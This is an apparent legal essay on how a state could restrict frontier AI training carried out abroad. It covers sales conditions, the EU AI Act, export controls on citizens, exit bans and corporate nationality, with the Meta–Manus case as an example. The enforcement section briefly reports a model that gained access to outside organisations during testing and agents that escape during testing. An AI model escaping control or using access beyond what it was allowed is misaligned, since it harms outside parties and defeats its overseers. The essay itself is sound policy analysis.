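State A may have no good claim over a training run on an isolated network in B, but it controls what companies sell in A. It could forbid anyone to sell a model in A if the developer trained it above the compute threshold, wherever the training took place. The ban would cover only the sale, but a company that wanted to sell its model in A would have to stay within the threshold when training it in B.

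States have long regulated foreign production in this way. A country that imports medicines, for example, may require foreign factories to follow its manufacturing standards, and may refuse shipments from factories that do not.

### Territorial extension and the Brussels effect

Joanne Scott calls this method "territorial extension" in *Extraterritoriality and Territorial Extension in EU Law* (2014). Such a law applies only when something happens at home, such as a sale, but compliance depends partly on conduct abroad. Scott distinguishes it from extraterritorial law, which needs no such event. A halt statute that bound everyone who trains models in B would be extraterritorial, while a sales ban would be territorial extension.

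Scott describes the EU as acting alone to push other states to act on cross-border problems, often in pursuit of goals those states have already agreed on. She thinks it inaccurate to say that the EU uses the method to export its own norms. State A could not claim that a halt statute pursues an agreed goal, because states have not agreed to halt AI training.

Ryngaert is more sceptical. In *Whither Territoriality* (2014), he describes the EU's reliance on territoriality as nominal when the EU sets conditions for foreign goods and services. The criticism has some force, because a company is formally free to stay out of a market but may feel that it has no choice if the market is large enough.

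Companies sometimes follow a large market's rules even for products they sell elsewhere. Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article about the EU. It is most likely when the market is too valuable to give up and making separate versions costs more than applying the strictest rule everywhere. Although a developer can easily switch off a feature for users in one country, it cannot undo part of a training run for them. The company would have to respect A's limit everywhere, train a smaller model for A, or leave A's market.

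### Charging for a whole flight

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar method in *Case C‑366/10* (2011). From 2012, an EU law required airlines to surrender emission allowances for flights that used EU airports. The number of allowances depended on emissions over the whole flight, even though a plane from San Francisco to London spends most of the journey outside European airspace. An American airline association and three airlines argued that the EU was regulating what they did over other countries and the high seas.

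The judges disagreed, holding that the EU may allow a commercial activity on its territory on condition that operators meet its environmental criteria, even if some of the pollution affecting the EU began elsewhere. A plane at an EU airport is on a member state's territory and fully subject to its jurisdiction, and the airline chose to fly that route. Advocate General Kokott had also found no breach of other states' sovereignty, according to the press release on the *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-366/10* (2011). In her view, the law gave airlines a reason to save fuel but set no rules for how they flew outside Europe.

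State A could argue that a model sold in A is like a plane that lands there, and that the training run is the earlier part of the flight. The comparison is reasonable, but the judgment is a limited precedent. It comes from the EU's own court, which looked only for manifest errors in how the EU legislature had applied customary international law. The airlines could keep flying as before if they paid, whereas A would shut the model out altogether. And after the United States, China and others protested, the EU suspended the charge for most flights to and from countries outside Europe.

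The court later took a similar approach to animal transport. In *Zuchtvieh*, a 2015 case about cattle on their way from Germany to Uzbekistan, it held that EU welfare rules covered the part of the journey outside the EU. Scott concludes from the case that EU law has no presumption against extending rules abroad in this way, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Comparing Extraterritoriality in the EU*.

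### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers providers that place a general-purpose AI model on the Union market, wherever they are based (*Article 2*). Such a model can perform a wide range of tasks. Placing it on the market means making it available there for the first time, even free of charge. If the company from the running example offered its model to customers in France, the Act would apply to it even though its seat is in C and its chips are in B.

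The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", who must address dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes a model to be capable enough for this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The ten thousand chips from the earlier calculation perform 10^19 operations a second, so they would pass that threshold after a million seconds, or just under twelve days. Unlike A's halt statute, the Act does not forbid the company to continue.

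The developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the developer learns that it will. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, developers plan large training runs and reserve the computing power in advance. A developer that intends to sell in the EU might therefore have to report a run in B before it ends.

A foreign provider must also appoint an authorised representative in the Union before it places a general-purpose model on the market. The representative must keep the technical documentation for ten years and cooperate with the authorities, according to the EU AI Act website. If the company breaks the rules, the representative must end the arrangement and inform the AI Office. The Commission can question the representative without sending officials abroad. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model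 poses a systemic risk.

### Enforcement in 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

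The Commission has since asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic about a model that gained access to three outside organisations during testing that summer. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that in early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

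Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, considers it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes during testing as put into service by the company. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the EU will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but thought that it applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Both spoke to Euronews, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

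The wording seems to favour Scannell. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase more naturally describes a planned trial than an escape. The official's argument is closer to the effects doctrine than to a condition of sale, because it relies on what the agent did in the EU. Even if the Commission wins, a developer could train a dangerous model abroad without breaking the Act, as long as the model did not escape into the EU or go on sale there.

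### Should a state regulate foreign training this way?

The dispute is most developed in copyright law. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Recital 106 states that this duty applies "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the copying for training took place. The stated reason is that no provider should gain an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards than the EU's.

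Rättzén warns that the offshore training loophole would make copyright worthless. A halt statute without a sales ban would have a similar loophole. If A stopped only its own developers, foreign companies could sell A's customers the models that local companies are barred from training. The local companies would have a strong reason to leave, and A would have moved the dangerous training abroad without reducing it.

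Scholars who think the EU has closed the copyright loophole argue that a policy for complying with EU copyright law would be meaningless unless the provider also had to comply with that law when it trained abroad. Poesen replies that the provider's duty is only to have a policy, and he cites Quintais as agreeing. A recital explains a law but cannot add a duty missing from its articles. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 108* also supports Poesen, because under it the AI Office should check whether the provider has met its duties without examining the training data work by work. State A could avoid this problem by writing the compute limit into the statute itself as a condition of sale.

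Noam Shemtov thinks the UK should not follow the EU's approach. The British government had consulted on whether its copyright rules should apply to training abroad when people in the UK use the resulting model. In *Against Extraterritorial Reach*, Shemtov (2026) argues that this would fit badly with public international law and with the territorial character of copyright. He considers the legal basis for the EU's approach uncertain and thinks it may not achieve its aims. He also expects that such a rule would discourage investment in the UK and limit its access to advanced AI.

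Shemtov's economic objection seems stronger than his legal one, at least for a halt statute. A ban on selling certain models in A does not depend on copyright's territorial limits, and A has clear authority over sales on its territory. But a medium-sized market has less influence over developers than the EU's. If A's market is small, its ban may mainly leave people in A without those models.

Rättzén also worries that developers will face several countries' conflicting copyright laws for the same training run. Compute limits conflict less, because a company can comply with all of them by complying with the lowest. But the strictest large market would then set the limit for every developer that wants to sell there, including those whose own governments chose a higher one.

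### Trade law and the shrimp dispute

A's market conditions must also comply with its trade treaties. The best-known dispute over rules about how a foreign product is made is *Shrimp/Turtle*, which the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) decided in 1998. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles, usually with a device that lets the turtles escape from the nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban.

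The Appellate Body accepted that such a ban could fall within an exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources. It did not decide whether the exception stops at a state's borders, because the turtles migrate through American waters and so had a sufficient link with the United States. But it ruled against the way the United States had applied the ban. The United States had required exporting countries to adopt essentially its own programme, and had refused even shrimp caught with the approved device if the exporting country was not certified. It had also negotiated seriously with some exporting countries but not others. After the United States changed its approach, Malaysia challenged it again and lost in 2001.

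A could learn from this by holding its own developers to the same limit, accepting foreign safeguards that work equally well, and negotiating with B and C before it closes its market. A might need a different legal exception, though, because a model that customers use over the internet is probably a service, and the WTO agreement on services has no exception for natural resources. It does have one for measures necessary to protect human life or health. A would have to show that its ban was necessary, and would again face the difficulty of estimating the chance of a disaster.

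### A model that nobody sells

If the company uses the model only for its own research in B, the sales ban does not apply. The AI Act has the same limitation. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a company's own use of an AI system counts as putting it into service only if that use is in the Union.

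A could extend its ban to products the company makes with the model, such as software or a smaller model trained on the model's answers. The AI Act already covers foreign providers and users of an AI system if its output is used in the Union. But a computer program usually carries no reliable sign of which model helped write it, so A would depend on records the company keeps abroad. The ban would still not reach a company that sells no such products in A.

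A tougher law could bar any company that trains above the threshold from selling anything in A. This would put pressure on a developer that earns a lot there from an older model, but that model is unrelated to the new run in B. By contrast, the airlines' emissions came from the flights that landed in Europe, and the American ban covered shrimp from fisheries that could harm turtles. The International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that a state need not continue trading with another unless a treaty or other specific duty requires it. A may therefore be free to exclude the company, but the exclusion would be more like a sanction than a condition on the product.

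### Deterrence and delay

How much a market condition deters depends on how much of the company's income it threatens. Suppose, as an illustration, that a new model would earn $10 billion worldwide and cost $3 billion. If A accounts for a tenth of the sales, a ban there reduces the profit from $7 billion to $6 billion, so the company will probably go ahead. If several states with a combined share *s* of the market impose the same ban, the profit in billions of dollars is

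10 × (1 − *s*) − 3.

This falls to zero only when *s* reaches 0.7, so the states would have to close 70% of the market to make the model unprofitable. Closing a smaller share might be enough if the company could earn almost as much from a model below the threshold, but even closing 70% might not stop a company that mainly wanted the model for its research.

A ban can also delay a training run. Investors may wait to see whether other states follow A, or the company may postpone training while it negotiates an exemption. But A's position weakens once the model exists, because the ban can no longer prevent the training and businesses in A will want the tools that their foreign competitors use. A company that expects A to give in therefore has little reason to wait.

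If the company sells the model in A anyway, A can fine it, but the fine is hard to collect if the company has no property in A, because courts elsewhere rarely enforce another state's penalties. Similarly, the AI Office can have a model withdrawn from the EU market, but it cannot shut down the chips used to train it in B.

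## Citizens who work on AI training abroad

A sales ban does not reach a model that the company keeps to itself. But some of the people who train that model are citizens of A, and international law lets A forbid them to take part wherever they are. Lawyers call this active nationality jurisdiction because it depends on the nationality of the person who acts.

Other states rarely object when a state applies its law to its own citizens abroad. A citizen abroad can ask her home state's consuls for help and return home when she likes, so it seems fair that she also keeps some duties to that state. The host state gives up little, because its own law still applies to her and her home state's police stay out of its territory.

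### *Blackmer* and the duties of absent citizens

Harry Blackmer, a US citizen, moved to Paris in 1924. The US government later served him in France with two subpoenas to testify on different dates at a criminal trial in Washington. He ignored both. A Washington court fined him $30,000 for each refusal, to be paid out of property it had seized in the United States.

In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the US Supreme Court upheld the fines. It reasoned that Blackmer still owed allegiance to the United States, so US authority over him raised "no question of international law". The Court asked only whether Congress had meant the statute to apply abroad, which it plainly had. It also held that the United States had not violated France's rights by giving a US citizen a notice there. The compulsory measures, from the seizure to the fine, all took place in the United States.

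A duty to come home and testify places almost no burden on the host state. A halt statute would go further by forbidding work that B allows and may want. Since 2009, Norway has similarly forbidden its citizens to buy sex anywhere, including in countries where doing so is legal.

Common-law countries use this power sparingly and usually name the offences one by one. English courts can try a British citizen for a murder committed abroad, but not for most thefts. Civil-law countries tend to have general rules. French criminal law covers the most serious crimes of French citizens anywhere, and lesser offences if the country where they happened punishes them too. Germany's general rule for its citizens has a similar condition, known as double criminality. If A had such a rule, it might not cover the training, which is lawful in B. In either tradition, A's legislature should say expressly that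 the ban applies to citizens abroad, whatever the local law.

### The US persons rule

The closest working model is an American export-control rule, section 744.6 of the Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers it. The rule forbids "US persons" to support certain foreign activities without a licence. The regulations define a US person as any citizen, permanent resident or protected person (such as a refugee), wherever they are, any company organised under US law, and anyone physically in the United States.

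The rule began with weapons, and the 2011 version in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Restrictions on certain activities of U.S. persons*, covered nuclear explosives and missiles, among other things. A 2018 statute required the President to also control US persons' activities connected with foreign military intelligence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security did so in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021).

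The eCFR's current *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* defines "support" broadly, to include shipping goods from one foreign country to another and "performing any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" a listed activity. An American engineer who joins a missile programme in a listed country therefore needs a licence even if she brings no American equipment or software, because her nationality is a sufficient link to the United States.

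In October 2022 BIS extended the rule to the production of advanced chips in China. A US person now needs a licence to deliver equipment to a plant that makes such chips, authorise the delivery or service the equipment, even if the equipment is foreign and otherwise outside US export rules. The rule covers plants of companies from China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and BIS normally refuses the licence. The rule does not cover clerical work such as arranging shipment.

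Within days, the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving any customer in China while it worked out which plants the rule covered, and American suppliers withdrew engineers from the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC. ASML's first response went further than the rule required, probably because a mistake could have exposed its staff to prosecution. BIS later narrowed the rule. The current text exempts individual Americans from the chip restrictions if they work for a company that is based in the United States or one of a list of mostly allied countries and is not majority-owned by a firm from China or another embargoed country.

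### Does the rule cover AI training?

The 13 August 2026 text of section 744.6 does not mention AI training. Training a commercial language model for a Chinese company does not by itself require an American to get a licence under this section.

The purpose of the model can change this. In a policy statement, BIS (2025) determined that access to advanced chips for AI training could enable military-intelligence and weapons uses in China and similar countries, and warned that such activities may require a licence. As the law blog CM Trade Law explains, the US persons rule applies when there is "knowledge" that someone will use the model for such a purpose. The statement is guidance, not an official rule, as A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded* points out, but the broad definition of support seems to lead to the same result. For example, an engineer who knowingly trains a model for Chinese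 military intelligence is performing employment that assists it.

BIS could go further, because in December 2022 Congress gave it authority over the activities of US persons, "wherever located", that relate to foreign military, security or intelligence services. BIS proposed wider controls in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), but they were not in the section two years later.

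State A is concerned about the training itself, regardless of who uses the model. It could copy the American definition of support, replacing weapons with training runs above the compute threshold. The ban would then cover an engineer who only writes code or prepares data for such a run. Under a law against "training", her work would only be preparation, but this ban would make the assistance itself an offence. State A would still have to prove that she knew what she was assisting, and someone who cleans data in a large company may not know how many operations the run will use.

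### China's controls on departure

China has concentrated on keeping its AI experts from leaving. Earlier in 2026 it began restricting foreign travel by leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (The Business Times, 2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. By late September the government had extended the controls to families, requiring spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives to get Beijing's approval even for short trips. This is not an outright ban, and it is unclear whether it applies to the families of all restricted staff.

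A separate regulation on leaving and entering China took effect on 15 September. Under Article 4, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the authorities may stop a citizen from leaving if she has broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. If a citizen commits offences abroad that endanger national security, the authorities may bar her from leaving again for six months to three years after she returns. The lawyers 宋 and 管 point out in *841 号令深度解读* (2026) that the regulation does not create a general duty to get approval before travelling. The approvals for AI staff must therefore have some other basis.

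Chinese authorities had reportedly already barred the chief executive of the AI firm Manus from leaving the country in March, while the American company Meta was trying to buy the firm, according to CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a Japanese commentary on the regulation. CISTEC considers that Article 4 now gives such exit bans a clear legal basis. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator has said the rules target people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not ordinary travellers. But Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told the news agency AFP that the security activities in question "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

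A state enforces an exit ban on its own territory. When an officer stops a traveller at Beijing airport, China does not have to claim authority over anything that happens abroad. A ban on working for a foreign project, however, regulates conduct abroad. It applies even to an engineer who left years ago, but the state can punish her only if she returns or has property at home.

If A copied the Chinese approach, it could stop its engineers from moving to C but could not recall those who had already gone. It would also need its territorial ban on directing training, because an engineer who cannot leave A can still send commands to B. The Chinese clause on offences abroad combines the two methods, since China judges what its citizen did in another country and then imposes the penalty at its own border.

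### The engineers in the running example

Suppose state A adopts a rule on the American model, and an engineer with only A's nationality has moved to state C. A can regulate the commands she sends from C because she is its citizen, and it can also forbid her to advise or manage the team.

If she is a citizen of both A and D, the 1930 Hague Convention on nationality allows each state to treat her as its national. A's claim to jurisdiction over her looks weaker if she inherited its nationality from a parent and has never lived there, because one could argue that she has no genuine connection with A. But states do apply their laws to such people, as the United States does when it taxes citizens who have never lived there.

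Permanent residents who go abroad are a harder case than citizens. The American rule covers them abroad, and the statute in *Blackmer* extended to witnesses "domiciled" in the United States. A has a reasonable claim over a resident whose home is in A and who spends a few months in B. If she has settled in C for good, her link to A is little more than her residence permit. A could cancel the permit, which is a decision about who may live on its own territory.

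Citizens can also give up their nationality. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese chip-equipment maker AMEC, had been a US citizen, but the company listed him as Chinese in its 2024 annual report. A person in his position no longer needs an American licence for work outside the United States, though he may have had other reasons for the change. A could still prosecute a former citizen for what she did before she renounced. Renouncing is fairly easy for someone with a second nationality, but an engineer with only A's nationality would become stateless, and many states do not let their citizens renounce in that case.

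A has no jurisdiction over the engineers from D on this ground, even if they do the same work in the same office as A's citizens. Whether A can bind the company that employs them all is a separate question, because companies acquire their nationality in other ways.

### Freedom to leave and to work

Under Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, everyone is free to leave any country, including their own. States may restrict this freedom where necessary for national security, among other reasons. But the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, wrote in 1999 that a state may not stop someone from leaving merely because she holds state secrets. An exit ban on every leading AI engineer would probably fail that test, and a ban on their families is harder to defend, since a spouse or child may know nothing about the technology. China has signed the Covenant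 but never ratified it. If A is a party, copying the Chinese controls would lead to a serious legal dispute.

A rule of conduct is less intrusive because the engineer may still leave A, live in C and take any job except work on a prohibited run. It still burdens someone whose main skill is managing very large training runs, and who may have moved to C before A passed the law. A should at least give her time to resign.

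A blanket ban could also make the project more dangerous. If the engineers who take A's warnings seriously obey the ban, the company loses its more cautious staff and trains the model anyway. The American rule is a licensing scheme, and A could similarly license its citizens to work on security or safety testing at foreign projects. Their work would also help the company, so A would have to decide whether making the training run safer justified that help.

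She might also be punished twice for the same work if B later passed its own halt statute, since A and B could each try her. The Covenant's rule against double jeopardy does not prevent this, because the Human Rights Committee reads it as applying only within one state. A could deduct any foreign sentence from its own, as German courts do. If B instead ordered her to continue, as some blocking statutes might, she could not obey both states.

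### Evidence and replacement staff

A may again need records held in B to convict an engineer who has come home, and B has little reason to hand them over if it permits the training. C would probably refuse to extradite her if she stays there, because extradition treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both states.

As in *Blackmer*, A could summon its other citizens on the team as witnesses and, if they refused, fine them and collect the money from their property in A. The fines would not work against people who own nothing there, and many legal systems would let witnesses stay silent if they may have committed the same offence. Developers sometimes list contributors in their technical reports. These lists are useful evidence, but developers could easily stop publishing them.

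Most engineers might obey without being prosecuted, as ASML's staff did, because they want to visit their families or move back one day. But the company can replace them. Suppose 30 of its 100 engineers are citizens of A and all of them resign. If they include the few people who know how to keep ten thousand chips working together, the training run may stop for months. With a year's warning, though, the company can train colleagues from D to take over. It can also give some of the work to AI agents, which have no nationality.

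The ban is therefore most useful when it takes effect quickly and the necessary skills are scarce. It would be much stronger if D passed the same law, since the company would then have to look for experienced staff among the citizens of other states.

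## The nationality of companies that move abroad

A ban on the company would be more powerful than a ban on A's citizens, because the company controls the work of all its engineers, wherever they come from. But a company can change its nationality much more easily than an engineer can, and states disagree on how to determine a company's nationality.

### Three tests

Under the incorporation test, a company has the nationality of the state under whose law it was formed. Britain and the United States generally use this test, which is easy to apply because public registers record where companies are incorporated. Under the seat test, traditional in Germany and France, a company has the nationality of the state where it has its headquarters, usually the place from which its directors actually run it. Under the control test, a company has the nationality of its owners.

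A state may use different tests of a company's nationality for different purposes. In *Daimler v Continental Tyre* (1916), a company registered in England tried to collect a debt during the First World War. Germans owned all but one of its shares, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that such a company could count as an enemy despite its English registration. Similarly, American chip export rules depend partly on where a buyer has its headquarters.

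None of the tests is ideal for a halt statute. Founders can incorporate a company within days in a country they have never visited. The seat is harder to fake, but a company whose board meets by video from five countries may not have an obvious one. The control test depends on who controls the company rather than on its paperwork, but a large AI developer may have investors from dozens of countries and no majority owner.

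### *Barcelona Traction*

The best-known international judgment on corporate nationality is *Barcelona Traction* (1970). The company supplied electricity in Catalonia, but its founders had incorporated it in Toronto in 1911. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948. Belgium sued Spain in the International Court of Justice on behalf of Belgian shareholders who it said owned most of the company.

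The judges dismissed the claim because the injury was to the company, Barcelona Traction, which was Canadian. They relied on a traditional rule that only the state where a company is incorporated and has its registered office has the right to claim. They added that no "absolute test of the 'genuine connection'" had found general acceptance for companies in this field. But they also noted that Barcelona Traction had kept its accounts and share register in Canada and held board meetings there for many years.

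The case concerned diplomatic protection, a state's right to take up its national's complaint against another state, rather than a state's authority to regulate. The judges worried that if every shareholder's state could bring a claim, competing claims would make international business insecure. That reason carries less weight for regulation, since several states often regulate the same company at once. The judgment therefore does not stop A from using the seat test or the control test in a halt statute. But governments still cite it in disputes over regulation because the Court has never given a comparable judgment on that subject.

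### Foreign subsidiaries

A company that expands abroad can open a branch, part of the same company, or set up a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. If a developer from state A trains a model through a branch in state B, A can regulate the developer directly. If the developer uses a subsidiary incorporated in B, the subsidiary is a national of B under the incorporation test and of A only under the control test. The two states may then give the subsidiary opposite orders.

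The truck maker Berliet ordered trailers and other equipment from Fruehauf-France for export to China, according to Quimbee's summary of *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*. Fruehauf-France was a French company, but the US embargo on China covered it because Americans owned most of it. In 1965, the US Treasury told Fruehauf-France's American parent to stop the sale.

The French directors, a minority on the board, went to court. A commercial court appointed an administrator to run the company for three months and deliver the trailers, and the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment. The appeal judges reasoned that breaking the contract could ruin the company and put more than 600 people out of work. The Treasury then dropped the matter, since the American parent no longer controlled its subsidiary. The French court had avoided ruling directly on US jurisdiction by removing the parent's control,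 on which that jurisdiction depended.

The dispute became much larger in 1982. The Polish government had imposed martial law in December 1981, and President Reagan responded by restricting American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which was building a pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the restrictions to foreign companies that were owned or controlled by Americans or used American technology under licence. The European Community protested that a company's nationality depended on its place of incorporation and registered office, and cited *Barcelona Traction*. Britain and France ordered companies in their territory to deliver the equipment anyway. Reagan lifted the restrictions that November.

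### The *Sensor* judgment

The District Court in The Hague examined the American rules in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982). A French company had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that record vibrations in the ground, for delivery to the Soviet Union. The seller, Sensor, was a Dutch company that belonged to a group based in Houston. It refused to deliver because of the embargo, and the buyer asked the court to order delivery.

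The judge started from the rule that a state generally may not regulate acts outside its borders and asked whether any exception applied. The United States could not rely on nationality, because Sensor was organised under Dutch law and had its registered office and headquarters in the Netherlands. A 1956 treaty between the two countries also recognised companies by the law under which they were formed.

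The protective principle did not justify jurisdiction either, because in the judge's view it did not cover the foreign-policy aim behind the embargo. The effects doctrine also failed, because the judge could not see how a Dutch company's sale of non-American goods to the Soviet Union would have direct and illicit effects in the United States. Sensor therefore had to deliver the goods.

A single judge decided this in urgent proceedings, in the state that wanted the sale to go ahead, and the treaty made the nationality question easier. But the decision matches what European governments said at the time. The United States still uses the control test. Since 2012, for example, its sanctions on Iran have covered foreign companies that Americans own or control, with the civil penalties falling on the American parent. However, the 1987 Restatement, an American work, took the view that a state may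 not ordinarily regulate a foreign company just because the state's nationals own it, though it allowed exceptional cases.

A would have stronger reasons than Reagan did if it wanted to prevent a disaster rather than express disapproval of another government. Those reasons may support its claim to jurisdiction under the protective principle, but they do not change the subsidiary's nationality.

### Pressure on the parent

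State A can avoid much of this difficulty by regulating the parent company. It could forbid a parent company in A from funding a prohibited training run or letting its subsidiaries carry one out, and punish the parent at home if it disobeys.

President Trump threatened to use taxes in a similar way on 20 November 2026. He said that US companies that build AI data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax", according to Newsday's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026). He argued that China would otherwise take all the data centres. Mollman's *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (2026) reports that he also said his administration would not allow a planned data centre in Finland. He did not name the company, but Google had announced in September that it would invest €13 billion at four sites in Finland, and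 Trump had objected to the plan at the time, according to *Trump* (2026) in the Finnish newspaper Kaleva.

Trump admitted that he had not yet told his officials about the tax. The White House repeated the remarks in a summary, but Stan (2026) points out in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* that none of its releases that day set out a policy. No bill or order appears to have followed by early December.

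He also did not make clear whether he meant a tax or a ban, since he said both that the companies would not be allowed to build abroad and that they could if they paid. The United States would have jurisdiction to do either to a company incorporated there. A new tax would normally need an act of Congress but not Finland's help, because the US tax authorities could collect it from the parent. Finland could still license the data centre and let a company from another country build it.

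The same kind of pressure could work on the operator of the data centre in B if it is a subsidiary of a cloud company in A. A could order the parent to withdraw the software updates and access keys that its staff in A supply. A court in B might appoint an administrator, as the French court did for Fruehauf-France, which could build trailers without its parent in Detroit. But the data centre's administrator could struggle to keep ten thousand chips running without the parent's help. The pressure works only while the parent stays in A, so a company that expects such an order has a reason to move the parent as well.

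### Manus leaves China

The Chinese AI company Manus tried to move its entire business abroad. Xiao Hong founded its parent company, Butterfly Effect, in China in 2022, and in March 2025 it launched an AI agent that was immediately successful. By mid-2025, the founders had replaced the Chinese corporate structure with a holding company in the Cayman Islands and an operating company in Singapore, according to Zhang (2026). They moved 40 core engineers to Singapore and laid off the other 80 employees.

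Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for about $2 billion. A Meta spokesperson said Manus would have no Chinese owners left and would end its operations in China. Once the sale closed, Manus was not a Chinese company under any of the three tests.

On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, ordered the parties to undo Meta's acquisition of Manus. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) infers that its legal basis was China's security review of foreign investment, because the office that issued the order administers that review. The review rules, in force since 2021, let the authorities examine a foreign purchase that may affect national security and reverse it if necessary. China had also considered its export controls and its rules on data transfers, but those do not allow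 it to reverse a sale.

The research firm Trivium China doubts that China's rules on foreign investment security review covered Meta's purchase of Manus. In *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*, the firm's head of technology research, Kendra Schaefer, points out that the rules apply to transactions within Chinese territory, while Meta had bought a business in Singapore.

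### What gave China authority over the sale?

China might argue that part of Manus had remained in China. Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that the review rules cover both direct and indirect investments in China. If the foreign holding company still owned a business or important assets there when Meta bought it, Meta had indirectly invested in China. This is the most conventional argument, because it relies on a business or assets within Chinese territory. It would more easily justify an order to separate what remained in China than an order to undo the whole sale.

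A broader argument is based on where the technology came from. Before the order, Zhang expected regulators to ask who had written the code and where, not where the holding company was registered. Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, describes the regulators' approach as "substance over form", under which the move to Singapore had not changed the character of the business because its technology, founders and engineering skills came from China. This reading fits O'Melveny's observation that the order referred to the Manus "project", not to any legal entity.

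If someone in Beijing sent controlled technology to Singapore without a licence, they broke Chinese law in China, and China can punish them under ordinary territorial jurisdiction. But authority over one unlawful transfer is different from lasting authority over every later owner of the business. Developers constantly rewrite their code, and after a few years little of the original may be left. If origin alone were enough to establish jurisdiction, the United States could make much the same claim over every company whose software began in an American laboratory.

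China's legal theory may have mattered less than its power over the founders. In March, a month before the order, China reportedly barred Manus's chief executive from leaving the country. Schaefer had wondered how China would enforce its decision when neither Manus nor Meta was in China. A founder who cannot go home to Singapore has a strong reason to cooperate. Meta had a reason too, since it earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers.

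The parties complied with China's order to reverse the deal. Manus announced on 11 August that it would become independent again and delete some user data from after 29 December 2025 (AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026)). By early September it was operating under its original founders (TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026)). Manus attributed the split to "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world". *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Meta had earlier maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law".

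China's leverage over the founders and Meta probably explains the result better than either legal argument. No court tested the order, and its single sentence does not commit China to any theory of jurisdiction, so it is a poor precedent for A to cite. It does illustrate what a powerful state can achieve when it can pressure the people whose cooperation it needs.

### The running example before and after the move

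Suppose citizens of A own 60% of the company in the running example until they sell that stake to buyers from C. The tests produce different results at each stage.

| Stage | Incorporation | Seat | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | A | A | A |
| Headquarters move to C | A | C | A |
| Company reincorporates in C | C | C | A |
| Buyers from C take over | C | C | C |

Until the company reincorporates, A can forbid it to train above the threshold in B. Once its headquarters are in C, though, C can regulate it too and might order it to continue training.

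After the company reincorporates in C, A can rely only on control, which European governments rejected as a basis for jurisdiction in 1982. A would do better to regulate the owners. It could forbid its citizens to finance the run or to vote their shares in favour of it. It might also order the majority to vote against the run, but a court in C could then protect the company from its shareholders, much as the French court protected Fruehauf-France.

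A should also check what the company left behind. Companies often move by setting up a new parent abroad and keeping the old company as a subsidiary. If that subsidiary still owns the older models or employs the engineers in A, A can forbid it to supply either for the new training run.

Once the buyers from C have taken over, A has no claim based on nationality. Its best opportunity to act was before the sale. A could have a law like China's that lets it review foreign purchases of AI companies. Its legal position would be much stronger than China's if it acted while the company was still incorporated in A.

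### Conditions on leaving

A could try to keep its authority by letting a frontier developer transfer its seat or reincorporate abroad only if the developer first promised to respect A's compute limit for, say, ten years. Because the company would make that promise while A still had full jurisdiction over it, A would have a better claim than if it declared a foreign company to be its own national.

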